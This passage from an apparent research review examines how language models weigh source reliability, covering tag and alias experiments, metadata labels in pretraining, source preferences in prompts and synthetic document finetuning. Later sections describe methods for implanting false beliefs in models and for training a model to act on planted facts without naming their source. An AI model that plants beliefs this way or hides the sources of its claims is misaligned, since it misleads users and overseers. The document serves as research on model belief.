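Krasheninnikov and colleagues find a refined version plausible. The model may retrieve only from where it stores reliable definitions, and get random noise when nothing is there. Retrieval would then never require information about which tag an alias had carried. They admit it is unclear why a probe could not distinguish this noise from a stored fact.

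A further experiment could help distinguish an effect on storage from an effect on retrieval. After the second stage, the model could be trained on new data in which statements with the unreliable tag are correct, then tested again on the old aliases. If the model had stored the original statements about those aliases but was not using them, its answers should improve without further training on those statements, whereas they should not improve if it had never linked the statements to the questions.

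### Learned tag meaning

The simplest reading is that the model learns what the tags mean. If it has learned that "asdfgh" means "is not", the second stage in effect trains it on "bgn is Darwin" and "qwe is not Curie", so we would expect its answers about bgn to be better.

To test this reading, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the random tags with the words "is" and "is not" and trained a model on the second-stage definitions. The "is" statements led to better answers when the researchers asked for a person's name, but not when they asked about attributes, such as the country where the person lived. The random tags had produced a gap on both kinds of question, so a difference in meaning alone reproduces only part of the effect. The comparison is imperfect because the control model skipped the first stage, in which the original model practiced answering questions about aliases.

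Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this reading insightful but not a principled explanation, mainly because it would not have led anyone to expect the result. A model that has learned that "asdfgh" means "false" can use this knowledge while the tag is in its context, for instance to predict the next words of the same document. That does not imply that the knowledge will change the model's outputs days or weeks of training later, when the tag is absent, and the training loss in neither stage requires it to.

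*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes a similar idea as abduction, which is reasoning from observations to a hypothesis that would explain them. Here the hypothesis is each source's reliability, and the model supports it by comparing the source's statements with answers elsewhere in the training data. This describes the first stage well. But to answer a question about a second-stage alias this way, the model would have to connect the alias with its source, and with the standard word order, the probe found no sign that it could.

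### Truthful personas

Joshi and colleagues start with web text, where writers differ in many ways at once, whereas the earlier accounts start with a tag that the experimenters made up. They assume that each text comes from an agent, such as the BBC or a conspiracy website, with its own beliefs and style, and that agents who tend to be truthful resemble one another. They say such a group shares a persona. A model that recognizes the persona from style or from a few familiar claims can predict that the writer will also be right about other subjects. They hypothesize that a language model infers the persona from the context, represents it in its activations and continues the text accordingly. It can do this only if the truthful writers in its training data have features in common.

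Joshi and colleagues looked for the persona in Alpaca, an early model finetuned to follow instructions, using questions about popular misconceptions from *TruthfulQA*. They used a linear probe to predict whether the model's answer would be truthful from its activations while it was still processing the question. The probe's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, peaked at about 65 percent, which is better than guessing. The score rose as the model processed more of the question. It stayed above chance in five of the six largest topic categories, so the probe was not just picking out topics the model knew well. But many *TruthfulQA* questions contain a false assumption, and Joshi and colleagues accept that the probe may be detecting such assumptions or the style of the question. Neither would show that the model had a general representation of a truthful author.

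The finetuning experiment gives the account more support. The researchers trained Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on 164 others that were factually unrelated.

| Finetuning data | Truthful answers, automated judge | Truthful answers, human raters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% |
| Truthful answers | 74% | 58% |
| Untruthful answers | 10% | 7% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 24% | 15% |
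| MS MARCO (search questions) | 38% | 21% |

Training on ordinary question answering did not make the model more truthful, as the last two rows show. A fifth of the data worked about as well as four fifths, which suggests that finetuning brought out a tendency the model already had rather than teaching it new facts. The effect also extended to whole categories of questions left out of training. But on a different collection of misconceptions, truthful finetuning raised the score only from 54 to 59 percent, well within the margin of error, while untruthful finetuning lowered it to 31 percent. The researchers also acknowledge that "No" is often the right answer in *TruthfulQA*, so a model can improve its score by learning to contradict the question.

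To test whether personas in the training data were responsible, Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on invented arithmetic. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction, and each equation began with a label for the agent who wrote it. In one version of the data, some agents used the true meaning at least 80 percent of the time for every operator, and others at most 20 percent. In the other version, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, so no group was truthful in general. The researchers then had the models complete equations in which an agent used an operator they had never seen that agent use. Models trained on data with truthful and untruthful groups gave the true result for a truthful agent and the false one for an untruthful agent. Models trained without those groups followed whichever known agent most resembled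 the one in the equation, and gave false results for the agent who had otherwise been the most truthful.

In a last test in this setting, the researchers trained probes to read the answer from the model's activations just before it wrote the result. The probes recovered the true result with 92 to 100 percent accuracy and the false result with 79 to 96 percent, whichever kind of agent had written the equation. Control probes for an unrelated operation reached less than 50 percent. The model had apparently computed both answers and then output the one that fit the agent. If large models do the same with natural text, a persona changes which claims a model states, but the claims of unreliable writers remain in its weights.

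Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar order of events without any agents or styles. They trained a one-layer model on pairs of claims that were either both true (99 percent of pairs) or both random. The model memorized the true facts within about 1,000 batches, but at that point it still predicted the true fact with near certainty after a false claim, even though the second claim in such a pair was random. Its activations separated true from false contexts only after about 7,500 batches, and its confidence after a false claim dropped at around the same time. In Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, the correct final word of a statement was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Ravfogel and colleagues offer the small model as a proof of concept and doubt that real models use exactly the same mechanism.

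In both studies, the context that signals reliability is present when the model makes its prediction, but in the alias experiments the question does not contain the tag. To explain the alias results, the persona account needs an extra assumption, which neither study tests. A model that reads "asdfgh qwe Curie" might be in an internal state associated with unreliable writers, and the training step might strengthen the link between qwe and Curie mainly for that state. An ordinary question would put the model in a different state, in which the link is weak. This would amount to a low gradient alignment between the statement and the question, so the two accounts could describe the same process.

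The account also depends on false claims coming from recognizable groups. Krestnikov shows what can happen when a model has no information about the author. Using models with 418 million to 3 billion weights, he kept the list of possible wrong solutions fixed and varied how the training text chose among them. When the model could learn to predict which error would appear, the share of probability on the correct solution fell from about 5 points above the level of simple frequency matching to 7 points below it. Joshi and colleagues had assumed that true and false answers are equally hard to compute. Krestnikov's result suggests that without signs of authorship, a model has much less reason to favor the correct answer when the errors are systematic.

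### Predictions for academic style and fiction

If gradient alignment is responsible, a model should learn more from a style when text in that style has helped it predict other text. The claims in a medical review recur in textbooks, news reports and advice to patients, so training on such reviews may have aligned their gradients with those of ordinary writing about medicine. The model should then learn more from a new claim in the same style. A conspiracy theory that thousands of websites repeat also helps predict a lot of text, even if it is false, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that such widespread support could mislead a model. A novel's claims about its hero mainly help predict sequels, reviews and fan pages, so the model should learn them for those settings and carry little over to factual questions. The conventions of a whole genre, such as what sunlight does to vampires, recur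 across many books and should affect the model more than one author's invention.

Under selective retrieval, by contrast, the model would store a novel as thoroughly as a textbook but not draw on it when answering factual questions. A question phrased like a story, or later finetuning on stories, could bring the novel's claims back. For selective retrieval to favor an academic article, the model would need to have learned to retrieve first from wherever it stores scholarly text, and the failed probe gives some reason to doubt that it sorts its knowledge by source in any simple way.

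The meaning a model has learned for a cue should matter most when the cue marks text as true or false, as an explicit disclaimer does. A scholarly style does not reliably mark text as true, since scholars also use it to state conjectures and to describe theories they reject. Style alone should therefore have little effect. A label marking a text as fiction should have more, although the "is not" control suggests that the label might change answers to direct questions without changing what the model infers from the claim.

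The persona account makes its strongest prediction about academic style, a feature that truthful writers could share. It also implies that a question's wording matters, because scholarly language in the question would evoke the truthful persona. Novelists are also recognizable as a group, but they are neither truthful nor untruthful in general. A model that learned a single expectation of truthfulness for the whole group would discount a novel's accurate street plan of Paris along with its invented hero. It might do better by learning narrower groups, with separate expectations for plot and setting. Joshi and colleagues found some sign of narrower groups in Alpaca, where the probe predicted truthfulness much better for questions about economics than for those about stereotypes.

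## Source labels attached to documents during pretraining

In the alias experiments, a random tag in front of a statement affected how well a finetuned model used that statement later. Developers can also attach labels earlier, during pretraining, by starting each document with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". This is called metadata conditioning, where metadata means information about a document that is not part of its text. At least one openly released model was trained this way. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes pretraining it on documents that began with their type, language, subject and source. Studies of such labels are closer to how developers build real models than the alias experiments are, but they mostly measure how quickly a model improves on general tests, not which claims it accepts.

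### Repeated facts among junk

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge a model can store. They generated short English biographies of invented people, giving each a random name, birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. Because the facts were random, a model could get them right only by memorizing them, and the researchers could calculate from its loss how many bits it must have stored. Models stored about 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures.

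The researchers then mixed this text with junk. One eighth of the training text consisted of biographies that each appeared 100 times. The rest described people drawn at random from a pool of 100 million, so each person appeared far less often, and in the smaller runs usually once or not at all. Both kinds of biography had the same form. In some runs, a special token marked the start of every repeated biography.

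| Other seven eighths of the text | Token before repeated biographies | Exposures to each repeated fact | Repeated knowledge stored, relative to 100 exposures without junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies from a pool of 100 million | No | 100 | About 1/20 |
| Same | No | 300 | About 1/3 |
| Same | No | 1,000 | About 3/4 |
| Same | Yes | 100 | About 1/2 |
| Same | Yes | 300 | The same |
| Biographies of only 1,000 people | No | 100 | The same |

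At 100 exposures, the token increased the stored knowledge about tenfold. Allen-Zhu and Li compare adding it to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph. The token had no meaning at first, so the model must have learned during training that the text after it was worth memorizing. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the gap, because the researchers put more effort into tuning the runs that went badly.

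A likely reason for the harm is that each training step on a one-off biography disturbs weights that also store the repeated facts. Junk about only 1,000 people did no harm, which fits this explanation, because a model soon predicts such text well and then changes little when trained on it. The token may have let the model memorize only the text that followed it. Marking the junk instead of the repeated biographies also worked, so the model needed a way to tell the two kinds of text apart, but the token did not have to mark the better one as reliable.

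Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment varied only how often biographies were repeated, although they call the repeated ones "useful" and, in the comparison with Wikipedia, write of "high-credibility data". All the biographies were equally fictitious, and the repeated ones were useful only in that memorizing them helped the model predict later training text. Usefulness in this sense doesn't depend on accuracy, so a rumor copied by a hundred websites would qualify and an accurate measurement that appears once would count as junk. The alias experiments, by contrast, kept the number of exposures equal and varied whether a source's statements agreed with other text.

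### Web addresses on real documents

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested labels on real web pages. For the first 90 percent of training, each document began with its website's domain name. The loss covered only the document's text, so the model was not trained to predict domain names. The last 10 percent of training used documents without domain names, to prepare the model for ordinary use. When the researchers kept the domain names throughout training, the model averaged 50.3 on ten tests given without them, compared with 55.7 for a model trained without domain names.

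With the final stage included, a model with 1.6 billion weights scored 56.7 after 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so training with the addresses took a third less data. Scores improve slowly this late in training, which is why a one-point gain corresponds to such a large saving. The gain was 0.2 points for a model with 600 million weights and 0.6 points for models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights.

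The researchers ran each experiment only once because of the cost. To estimate how much scores vary by chance, they repeated the last tenth of an ordinary run with different data, and the average score varied by about 0.1 points. This probably understates how much two complete runs would differ, because the repeats shared the first nine tenths of training. Results were also uneven across tests. The 1.6-billion-weight model gained 5.2 points on elementary science questions and 0.2 on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but lost between 0.9 and 1.6 points on three tests of common sense.

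### Why a label helps prediction

A simple example in *Steerable by Design* (2026) shows how a label can help without any connection to truth. Suppose that a corpus mixes text from Wikipedia and Reddit. Without labels, the model has to infer the source from the text so far, and its prediction is an average over the possible sources:

P(next word | text so far) = sum over sources of P(next word | text so far, source) × P(source | text so far)

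If a word has a probability of 0.6 in a Wikipedia article and 0.1 in a Reddit post, and the opening words fit both sites equally well, the model should give the word a probability of 0.35. If the word appears, the loss is 1.05. With a Wikipedia label, the probability rises to 0.6 and the loss falls to 0.51. The label would help just as much if both sites were full of errors, as long as their writing still differed.

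Labels may also make training more efficient. Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora (2025), in *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs*, studied training in which the model sees helpful extra text that the loss does not cover, as with the web addresses. They proved that such text can exponentially reduce the number of training examples needed for a simplified version of a multi-step reasoning task. They attribute the benefit to a more accurate gradient. A domain name contains far less information than the task-relevant text they studied, so the benefit from source labels may be smaller.

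To find out whether the meaning of an address matters, Gao and colleagues replaced each one with a random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0". Documents from the same website still shared a label, but the label no longer showed what kind of site it was. The average score was again 56.7. Short topic descriptions written by another model, such as "technology leader biography", did almost as well at 56.6. The score fell to 56.2 when the researchers kept only the ending of each address, such as "org", which puts documents into a few very large groups. They conclude that labels help mainly by grouping documents.

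This test shows that a model does not need the words in an address, but it does not rule out that the model learns which sources to trust. The tags in the alias experiments were also random strings, and the model still learned to treat them differently because one had been reliable and the other had not. A random string that always appears above Wikipedia articles could come to mean the same thing to the model as the real address. Gao and colleagues leave open whether the model learns to prioritize documents from useful sources or forms a better-organized representation of the corpus without any information about quality.

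### Quality scores

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) found that labeling documents with their full web addresses made training more efficient, while quality scores and broad topic categories brought no clear benefit. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, and the labeled models saw labels on 90 percent of the documents throughout training. With full addresses, a model needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on all 100 billion. Adding the quality score to the address reduced the average result to 46.1, compared with 47.8 for the address alone and 46.7 for ordinary training. These results count against the idea that labels help by marking which documents deserve attention, since a direct rating of quality should then work at least as well as an address.

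The quality score in this comparison was crude. A classifier had rated each page's educational value from 0 to 5 in whole numbers, and the dataset kept only pages rated 3 or higher, so the label had three possible values. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) used the classifier's score to one decimal place in a follow-up, *Beyond URLs*. This finer score saved about as much data as the address did. They also tried putting labels after the document, where the model had to predict them. The table gives average scores on nine tests.

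| Label | Before the document | After the document |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score, three values | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality score, one decimal place | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, 576 categories | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Five meaningless tokens, the same for every document | 47.1 | Not tested |

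The researchers averaged three runs for each label that beat ordinary training, but they reused the earlier study's score for ordinary training, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences. The results still suggest that a label's precision matters more than whether it describes quality, because free-form descriptions of topic and format helped as much as fine quality scores. The benefits of the address and the fine quality score did not add up when the two were combined. A model trained with both learned faster at first but ended about level with a model trained without labels.

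Each part of an address contributed on its own. The domain name alone gave an average of 47.2 and the path alone 46.9, compared with 47.7 for the whole address. The path often summarizes the page, as in "/wiki/Metadata", so the model can predict some of the document's words by copying them from it. The researchers think this is why addresses also lowered the training loss unusually fast.

*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested quality labels on a larger scale at NVIDIA. A language model graded documents on writing style, expertise, educational value, density and accuracy of facts, and efficiency, and the researchers put the overall grade, from "low" to "high", in front of the text. In a model with 7.5 billion weights, pretrained from scratch, the grades raised the average test score from 43.1 to 48.7. Only the mathematics and code documents had grades in that run,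 so the label also identified the kind of text, and most of the largest gains were in those subjects. In other runs, which continued training an existing model on mathematics or code, the grades reduced the compute needed by a factor of up to 2.8, even counting the compute used for grading.

These savings depended on putting a label in front of the test question as well. Without one, the model scored close to a model trained in the ordinary way, so it had apparently learned to give better answers mainly after a label for high quality. Gao and colleagues also found that a label at test time affected the answers. Their model answered 60.9 percent of a set of common-sense questions correctly after the address of a trivia site and 53.6 percent after the address of the message board 4chan. The weights were identical, so the address affected how the model used what it had stored. In the alias experiments,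 by contrast, the test questions carried no tag.

### When labels make a model worse

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, training with web addresses helped only when the prompt included five solved examples before the question. With no examples, the model trained with addresses scored 46.9 and the ordinary model 46.7. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi also tried Gao and colleagues' two-stage schedule and found no improvement over ordinary training, with or without examples. They suggest that differences in the data, the model and the testing software may explain the lack of improvement.

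In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why prompt length matters. They used artificial grammars, which are rules for generating sequences of symbols. Each sequence grew in five steps, and each step used one of two sets of rules, which gave 32 possible grammars. During training, half the sequences began with labels that revealed none, one, three or all five of these choices. They then gave each model the start of a new, unlabeled sequence and checked whether it completed the sequence grammatically.

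| Choices revealed by the labels in training | First 5 symbols given | First 10 | First 25 | First 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Detailed labels made performance much worse on the shortest prompts. A full set still lowered accuracy from 83 to 74 percent on prompts of 10 symbols, and made little difference on longer ones. Labels that revealed one or three choices helped a little on prompts of 25 or 50 symbols. Probes of the models' activations suggest why detailed labels hurt on short prompts. After five symbols, the unlabelled model's activations contained information about which grammar was in use, but those of models trained with three or five labels contained almost none. In terms of the equation above, labels make it easier to learn what each source writes,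 but they give the model less practice at identifying the source. A long prompt makes the source easy to identify, and the model can then benefit from what it has learned about each one.

The models' average loss on unlabelled text was nearly identical, even at the positions where the accuracy of their completions differed most. Measuring only loss would have missed both the benefit and the harm. The result also matters for research on belief. A typical question about a claim is short and gives little sign of a source, so a model trained with labels might fail to produce a source's claims even if it had learned them well. Real questions, though, contain familiar words and names, which reveal more about their likely sources than five symbols reveal about a grammar.

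### Learning faster and believing more

Together, the experiments on real text provide fairly good evidence that some labels let a model reach a given test score with less data. They do not show whether a model learns a new claim more readily from a reliable site than from an unreliable one, because an average test score cannot reveal that difference. The score would also rise if labels helped the model learn equally from encyclopedias, message boards and novels, since the encyclopedias contain many of the answers. None of these studies introduced the same new claim under both reliable and unreliable source labels and then tested whether the model had learned it.

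Two results in *Beyond URLs* also show that labels can help without giving the model any information it could use to decide whom to trust. Putting the same five meaningless tokens at the start of every document raised the average score by 0.4 points. The model attended to these tokens differently depending on the document's quality, which it must have inferred from the text itself. Labels at the end of documents also helped in some cases, even though the model had already predicted every word of the document by then. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues suggest that having to predict the label helps the model represent the document's main features. In the alias experiments, by contrast, the tag effect was weak or absent when the tag came last.

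Of the tests used in these studies, *TruthfulQA* comes closest to measuring trust. It tests for popular misconceptions and was one of the ten tests that Gao and colleagues used. If labels taught models to favor reliable sources, scores on it should rise consistently.

| Model size (weights) | Ordinary training | Training with web addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| 1.6 billion | 35.2 | 38.5 |
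| 3 billion | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| 8 billion | 35.2 | 35.0 |

*TruthfulQA* scores rose at only one of the four model sizes. At that size, they also rose by 2.2 and 7.5 points with two other collections of web text, so the improvement may be real for that model. But *TruthfulQA* is a poor measure of how well informed a model is. The ordinary 1.6-billion-weight model's score fell from 39.1 early in training to 35.2 at the end, while its average over all ten tests rose from 48.7 to 55.7.

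Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment comes closer to showing a difference between sources, because the special token led the model to store far more of one kind of text when it was mixed with another. It shows that a label can direct a model's limited capacity toward text that is useful to memorize, whether or not that text is true.

A direct test of trust would extend the two-stage design of the alias experiments to pretraining. Researchers would assign a different random label to each of two groups of documents matched in style, topics and number of exposures. The rest of the corpus would confirm one group's claims and contradict the other's. If only grouping matters, the model should later learn new claims equally well under both labels.

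## How models weigh sources they read in the prompt

A trusted name can affect what a model learns from ordinary documents only if the model can tell trusted names from others. Researchers can check this without any training by putting conflicting texts in the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers, and seeing which text the answer follows. The same conflict arises when an assistant searches the web and retrieves pages that disagree.

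### Invented facts from different sources

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 openly released models with between 3 billion and 72 billion weights. The questions were about invented people, buildings and companies, so the models could not rely on what they already knew. One prompt shows two tables about a fictional Sarah Kim that differ only in her date of birth, 15 October 1986 or 14 August 1987, and the model has to pick a date. A heading attributes each table to a source, such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights or a social media user called @AthleticStub3286. The study also used newspapers and named individuals as sources. Every source was fictional, so a model could judge a source only by its type.

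To isolate the effect of the source, they compared the model's probability for an answer with and without the attributions:

source preference = P(answer A, with sources) − P(answer A, without sources)

Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 0.55 when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 0.70 when the 1986 table is attributed to the registry and the 1987 table to a social media user, the model's preference for the registry is 15 percentage points. The researchers showed each pair of tables in both orders because many models favored a table based on its position.

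All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". The overall ranking put government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to both individuals and social media users. The overall ranking stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions. It also held in 11 models when they added a "Can't be answered" option, which most models rarely chose even though nothing in the tables could settle the question.

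Models favored newspapers with a large circulation and users with many followers. The preference for high-circulation newspapers vanished when the researchers relabeled the circulation figure as an article ID, so the models were not just responding to large numbers. An academic title such as "Prof." had only a weak effect.

A model can rank sources consistently even when it only slightly prefers one to another. In tests, the 4-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 preferred a government agency to no source by 29.6 points, but to a social media user by only 3.4 points.

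### Repetition

Schuster and colleagues then tested prompts in which a government table appeared once and the social media version appeared more than once. The table below gives the average change in source preference, compared with a prompt in which each appeared once.

| Support for the social media version | Change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, from two different users | 33.9 points |
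| One table, attributed to both users | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables, both from the same user | 30.0 points |

Whenever the social media table appeared twice, all the models preferred it to the government's. A second copy from the same user had almost the full effect, while a second user's name made little difference without a second copy. An ideal reader might instead give some extra weight to a second user, who could have checked the date independently, but none to a user who posts the same table again.

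Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking of sources. Finetuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained the small Gemma model to give the same answers with and without repetition, and also told it to consider credibility. The effect of repetition when government and social media sources conflicted then fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

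The models' weights stayed fixed in these tests, so repetition must affect how a model combines the texts in its prompt, as well as what it learns through extra training updates. A poor source that repeats itself could therefore outweigh a good one both in training and in the prompt.

### Users and documents

*How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares how 27 models treat claims from users and documents. The models answered multiple-choice questions on common sense and mathematics. Before each question, the prompt could include a claim about the answer attributed to the user, one attributed to a document, or both. Some claims were right and others wrong.

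The researchers estimated how much a correct claim from each source multiplied the odds of a correct answer. For GPT-4o on the common-sense questions, a correct claim from the user multiplied the odds by 7.9 and one from a document by 10.5. Dividing the user's figure by the document's gives a ratio of 0.75, and a ratio below 1 means that the document had more influence. The ratio was below 1 in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set. It ranged from 0.43 to 1.55, so some models clearly favored the user.

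Post-training generally led models to give more weight to documents. Meta's Llama models on average favored the user before post-training and documents afterward, with the ratio falling from 1.19 to 0.85. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the average ratio fell from 0.95 to 0.84. In one exception, the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model's ratio on mathematics rose from 0.76 to almost 1. Li and colleagues suggest that post-training may reward reliance on authoritative sources, but did not test this. Because post-training changes these preferences, an assistant's preferences are a poor guide to how its pretraining weighted different sources.

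The models preferred documents, but they were not good at rejecting errors. When a model's own answer was wrong and a source supplied the right one, the model adopted it in 78 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the source and the question set. When the model's own answer was right and the source was wrong, it kept its answer in only 31 to 41 percent of cases. The models were more likely to give up a right answer when the wrong one came from a document.

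Finetuning the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a mixture of right, wrong and conflicting claims raised the rate at which it kept a correct answer from 18 to 67 percent. But the rate at which it accepted a correction fell from 92 to 65 percent, so some of the improvement may reflect a general tendency not to change its answer.

### Credible style and relevance

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) found in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* that models responded little to signs of credibility. The researchers collected passages from real web pages on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. In each prompt, they gave the model one passage that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", and told it to answer from the passages alone. A passage's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

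The researchers then had another model edit the "yes" passages, and compared each edit with a control edit that only added "Thanks for reading!" Adding scientific references, using technical language or making the tone more objective either made no difference or lowered the win rate. Opening the passage with a statement that it was about the question raised the win rate substantially. Relevance therefore affected the models' answers more than features that people associate with credibility.

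Some edits may have changed the passages' relevance as well as their style. The longest phrase shared with the question averaged 2.4 words in passages that gained only an author's contact details, and 2.0 words in passages rewritten in technical language. A model may treat a passage as less relevant if it uses a specialist's term where the question uses an everyday word, which could hide any benefit from sounding expert.

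The ranking in *Whose Facts Win?* is compatible with these results. Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and page headings, so the models had to judge credibility mainly from the writing. Schuster and colleagues named the sources and used tables that were equally relevant and identical in style, so the models had almost nothing but the source to base a choice on. A model could use a source's name to decide between otherwise equal texts and still ignore a scholarly style when one passage addresses the question more directly. The models also differ in age, and newer ones may respond to style differently.

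Li and colleagues provide some evidence that source labels matter less in more natural text. They compared bare statements of an answer with claims written to fit the question's context. With the contextual claims, the ratio of user to document influence rose from 0.85 to 0.97 on common sense and from 0.84 to 0.99 on mathematics. The models still relied heavily on these claims, but those attributed to the user had almost as much influence as those attributed to a document.

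### Ratings and choices

A model's rating of a source does not always match its use of that source. Schuster and colleagues asked 13 models directly which of two sources was more credible, without any tables, for 15 pairs of source types. In 139 of the 195 comparisons, the direct question produced a stronger preference in the same direction as the model's choices between tables. In 38, it reversed a significant preference. Wan and colleagues found little correlation between the credibility scores models gave passages and the passages' win rates.

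*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested a model with coincidental evidence. The evidence helped the model reach correct answers, but the model's confidence did not properly reflect how unreliable the evidence was. So even when a model correctly judges a source in its prompt, it may not give that source the right weight.

### False statements placed in the prompt

Following a claim in the prompt is also different from treating it as knowledge. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a model to treat any statement inside a special tag in the prompt as something it already knew. They finetuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about roughly a thousand facts, mostly false, and put each document's fact in the tag before the document. They then tested the model on false facts that were not in its training data.

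The belief rate counts a response only if it acts on the false fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt, even in the model's written reasoning. For example, if the tagged fact is that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, a response that calculates the company's age from 1995 passes unless it first writes "the provided facts state". The original Qwen3-8B almost never passed, because it nearly always mentioned where the fact came from. In a separate test, a user twice told the model that reliable sources contradicted it. The original model still asserted the false fact in 0.6 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for the finetuned model.

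The finetuned model's belief rate was 0.77 when the tag held a single sentence, but only about 0.4 when it held a news article or policy document making the same claim. The model was also more likely to mention its source when that source was a document. The lower belief rate may not hold for documents in general, because the finetuning had put only single sentences in the tag. The gap also largely closed after reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag. Sutradhar and Roger caution that such training could teach a model to stop naming its source without changing how much it believes the claim.

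The researchers therefore also examined the model's activations with a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of the network into the words they would make likely in the output. They counted how many of the top ten words expressed falsity, such as "wrong" or "mistaken", at the point where the model had just read the tagged fact.

| Model | Statement in the tag | Average number of falsity words |
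|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Finetuned on documents asserting one false fact, with no tag | That false fact | 0.006 |
| Same | Other false facts | 0.324 |
| Finetuned to act on the tag | False | 0.013 |

The original model's activations thus marked false statements as false when it read them. After finetuning on documents that asserted one of those statements, the mark almost disappeared for that statement. The finetuned models still marked other false statements, but less than the original did, so some of the change was general. The count is only a rough sign of belief, because a model could represent a statement as false without making any of the listed words likely.

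### Judging a source and updating on it

When a model reads a prompt, its activations can encode whether a source is credible or a claim is false. The model can use that information in its answer because the source and the claim are both still in the prompt. In training, the gradient determines how the weights change, so such information about a document affects them only through the model's predictions and the activations that produce them.

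A model's assessment of a source need not move its predictions toward the truth. Training pushes the model toward each observed word in proportion to one minus the probability the model gave that word. Suppose a model recognizes a document as a hoax and gives a certain false claim a probability of 0.4. The push toward the claim is then 0.6, compared with 0.99 if the model had expected an accurate article and given the claim 0.01. Recognizing the hoax weakens the push but doesn't reverse it. If the model instead judges the claim false without expecting the author to make it, the probability stays low and the push is close to its maximum.

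A model's judgment that a text is dubious could also confine the resulting change mainly to contexts that seem equally dubious. The persona account would need to assume this for the alias experiments. But the training loss does not require it, and the tags in those experiments mattered far more when the definition was in the same prompt as the question than when the model had seen it only in training.

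The lens results fit this distinction. The model could already flag such claims as false before it was finetuned on false documents, but the finetuning removed the flag. However, Sutradhar and Roger measured the flag on short statements in a prompt and did not check whether it appeared while the model was training on the longer documents. Disclaimers give more direct evidence that judgment and learning are separate, since a model can recognize a disclaimer when asked about it and still absorb the claim in training.

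## Credible names, technical language and disclaimers in realistic training documents

Slocum and colleagues tested disclaimers, famous names and technical language in training documents that read like news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They mainly studied how deeply a model can come to accept a falsehood, and the tests of credibility are in a short part of the appendix. Those tests kept the claim fixed and changed the signs of who was making it, which none of the pretraining studies with source labels did.

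### How synthetic documents implant a claim

Synthetic document finetuning starts with a "universe context", which spends several paragraphs describing a world where a false claim is true. In one example, the claim is that financial traders unconsciously favor prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. The universe context credits the discovery to a Dr. Elena Marconi, cites an Oxford institute's analysis of 14 million trades and explains the effect with a Stanford neuroscientist's brain scans. This detail makes the claim more believable and settles questions that a single sentence would leave open. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, a reader would want to know whether the Earth's year was still the same length.

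A language model then lists types of document, proposes specific documents of each type, writes them in full, and finally critiques and revises them. The standard corpus has 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million in total, and costs about $80 to generate.

The researchers put the same short prefix before every document, excluded the prefix from the training loss, and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without these steps, the trained model tended to mention the claim in unrelated contexts. For example, a model trained on a false account of a drug for the nerve disease ALS might mention the drug when a user asked about careers in health policy. The prefix reduced these intrusions by giving the model a cue for when to raise the subject, and it had little effect on the model's belief in the claim or its answers to direct questions.

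In most of the experiments, the researchers finetuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open, post-trained model from Meta. They used next-word prediction but trained a small set of added weights instead of the model's own 70 billion. They trained each model on one of 24 false claims, which they sorted into four grades of plausibility. The knowledge cutoff in the table is the date when a model's original training text ends.

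| Grade | Example | Conflict with what the model has learned |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | None |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Conflicts with reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Conflicts with technical knowledge, but looks plausible |
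| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Conflicts with basic knowledge |

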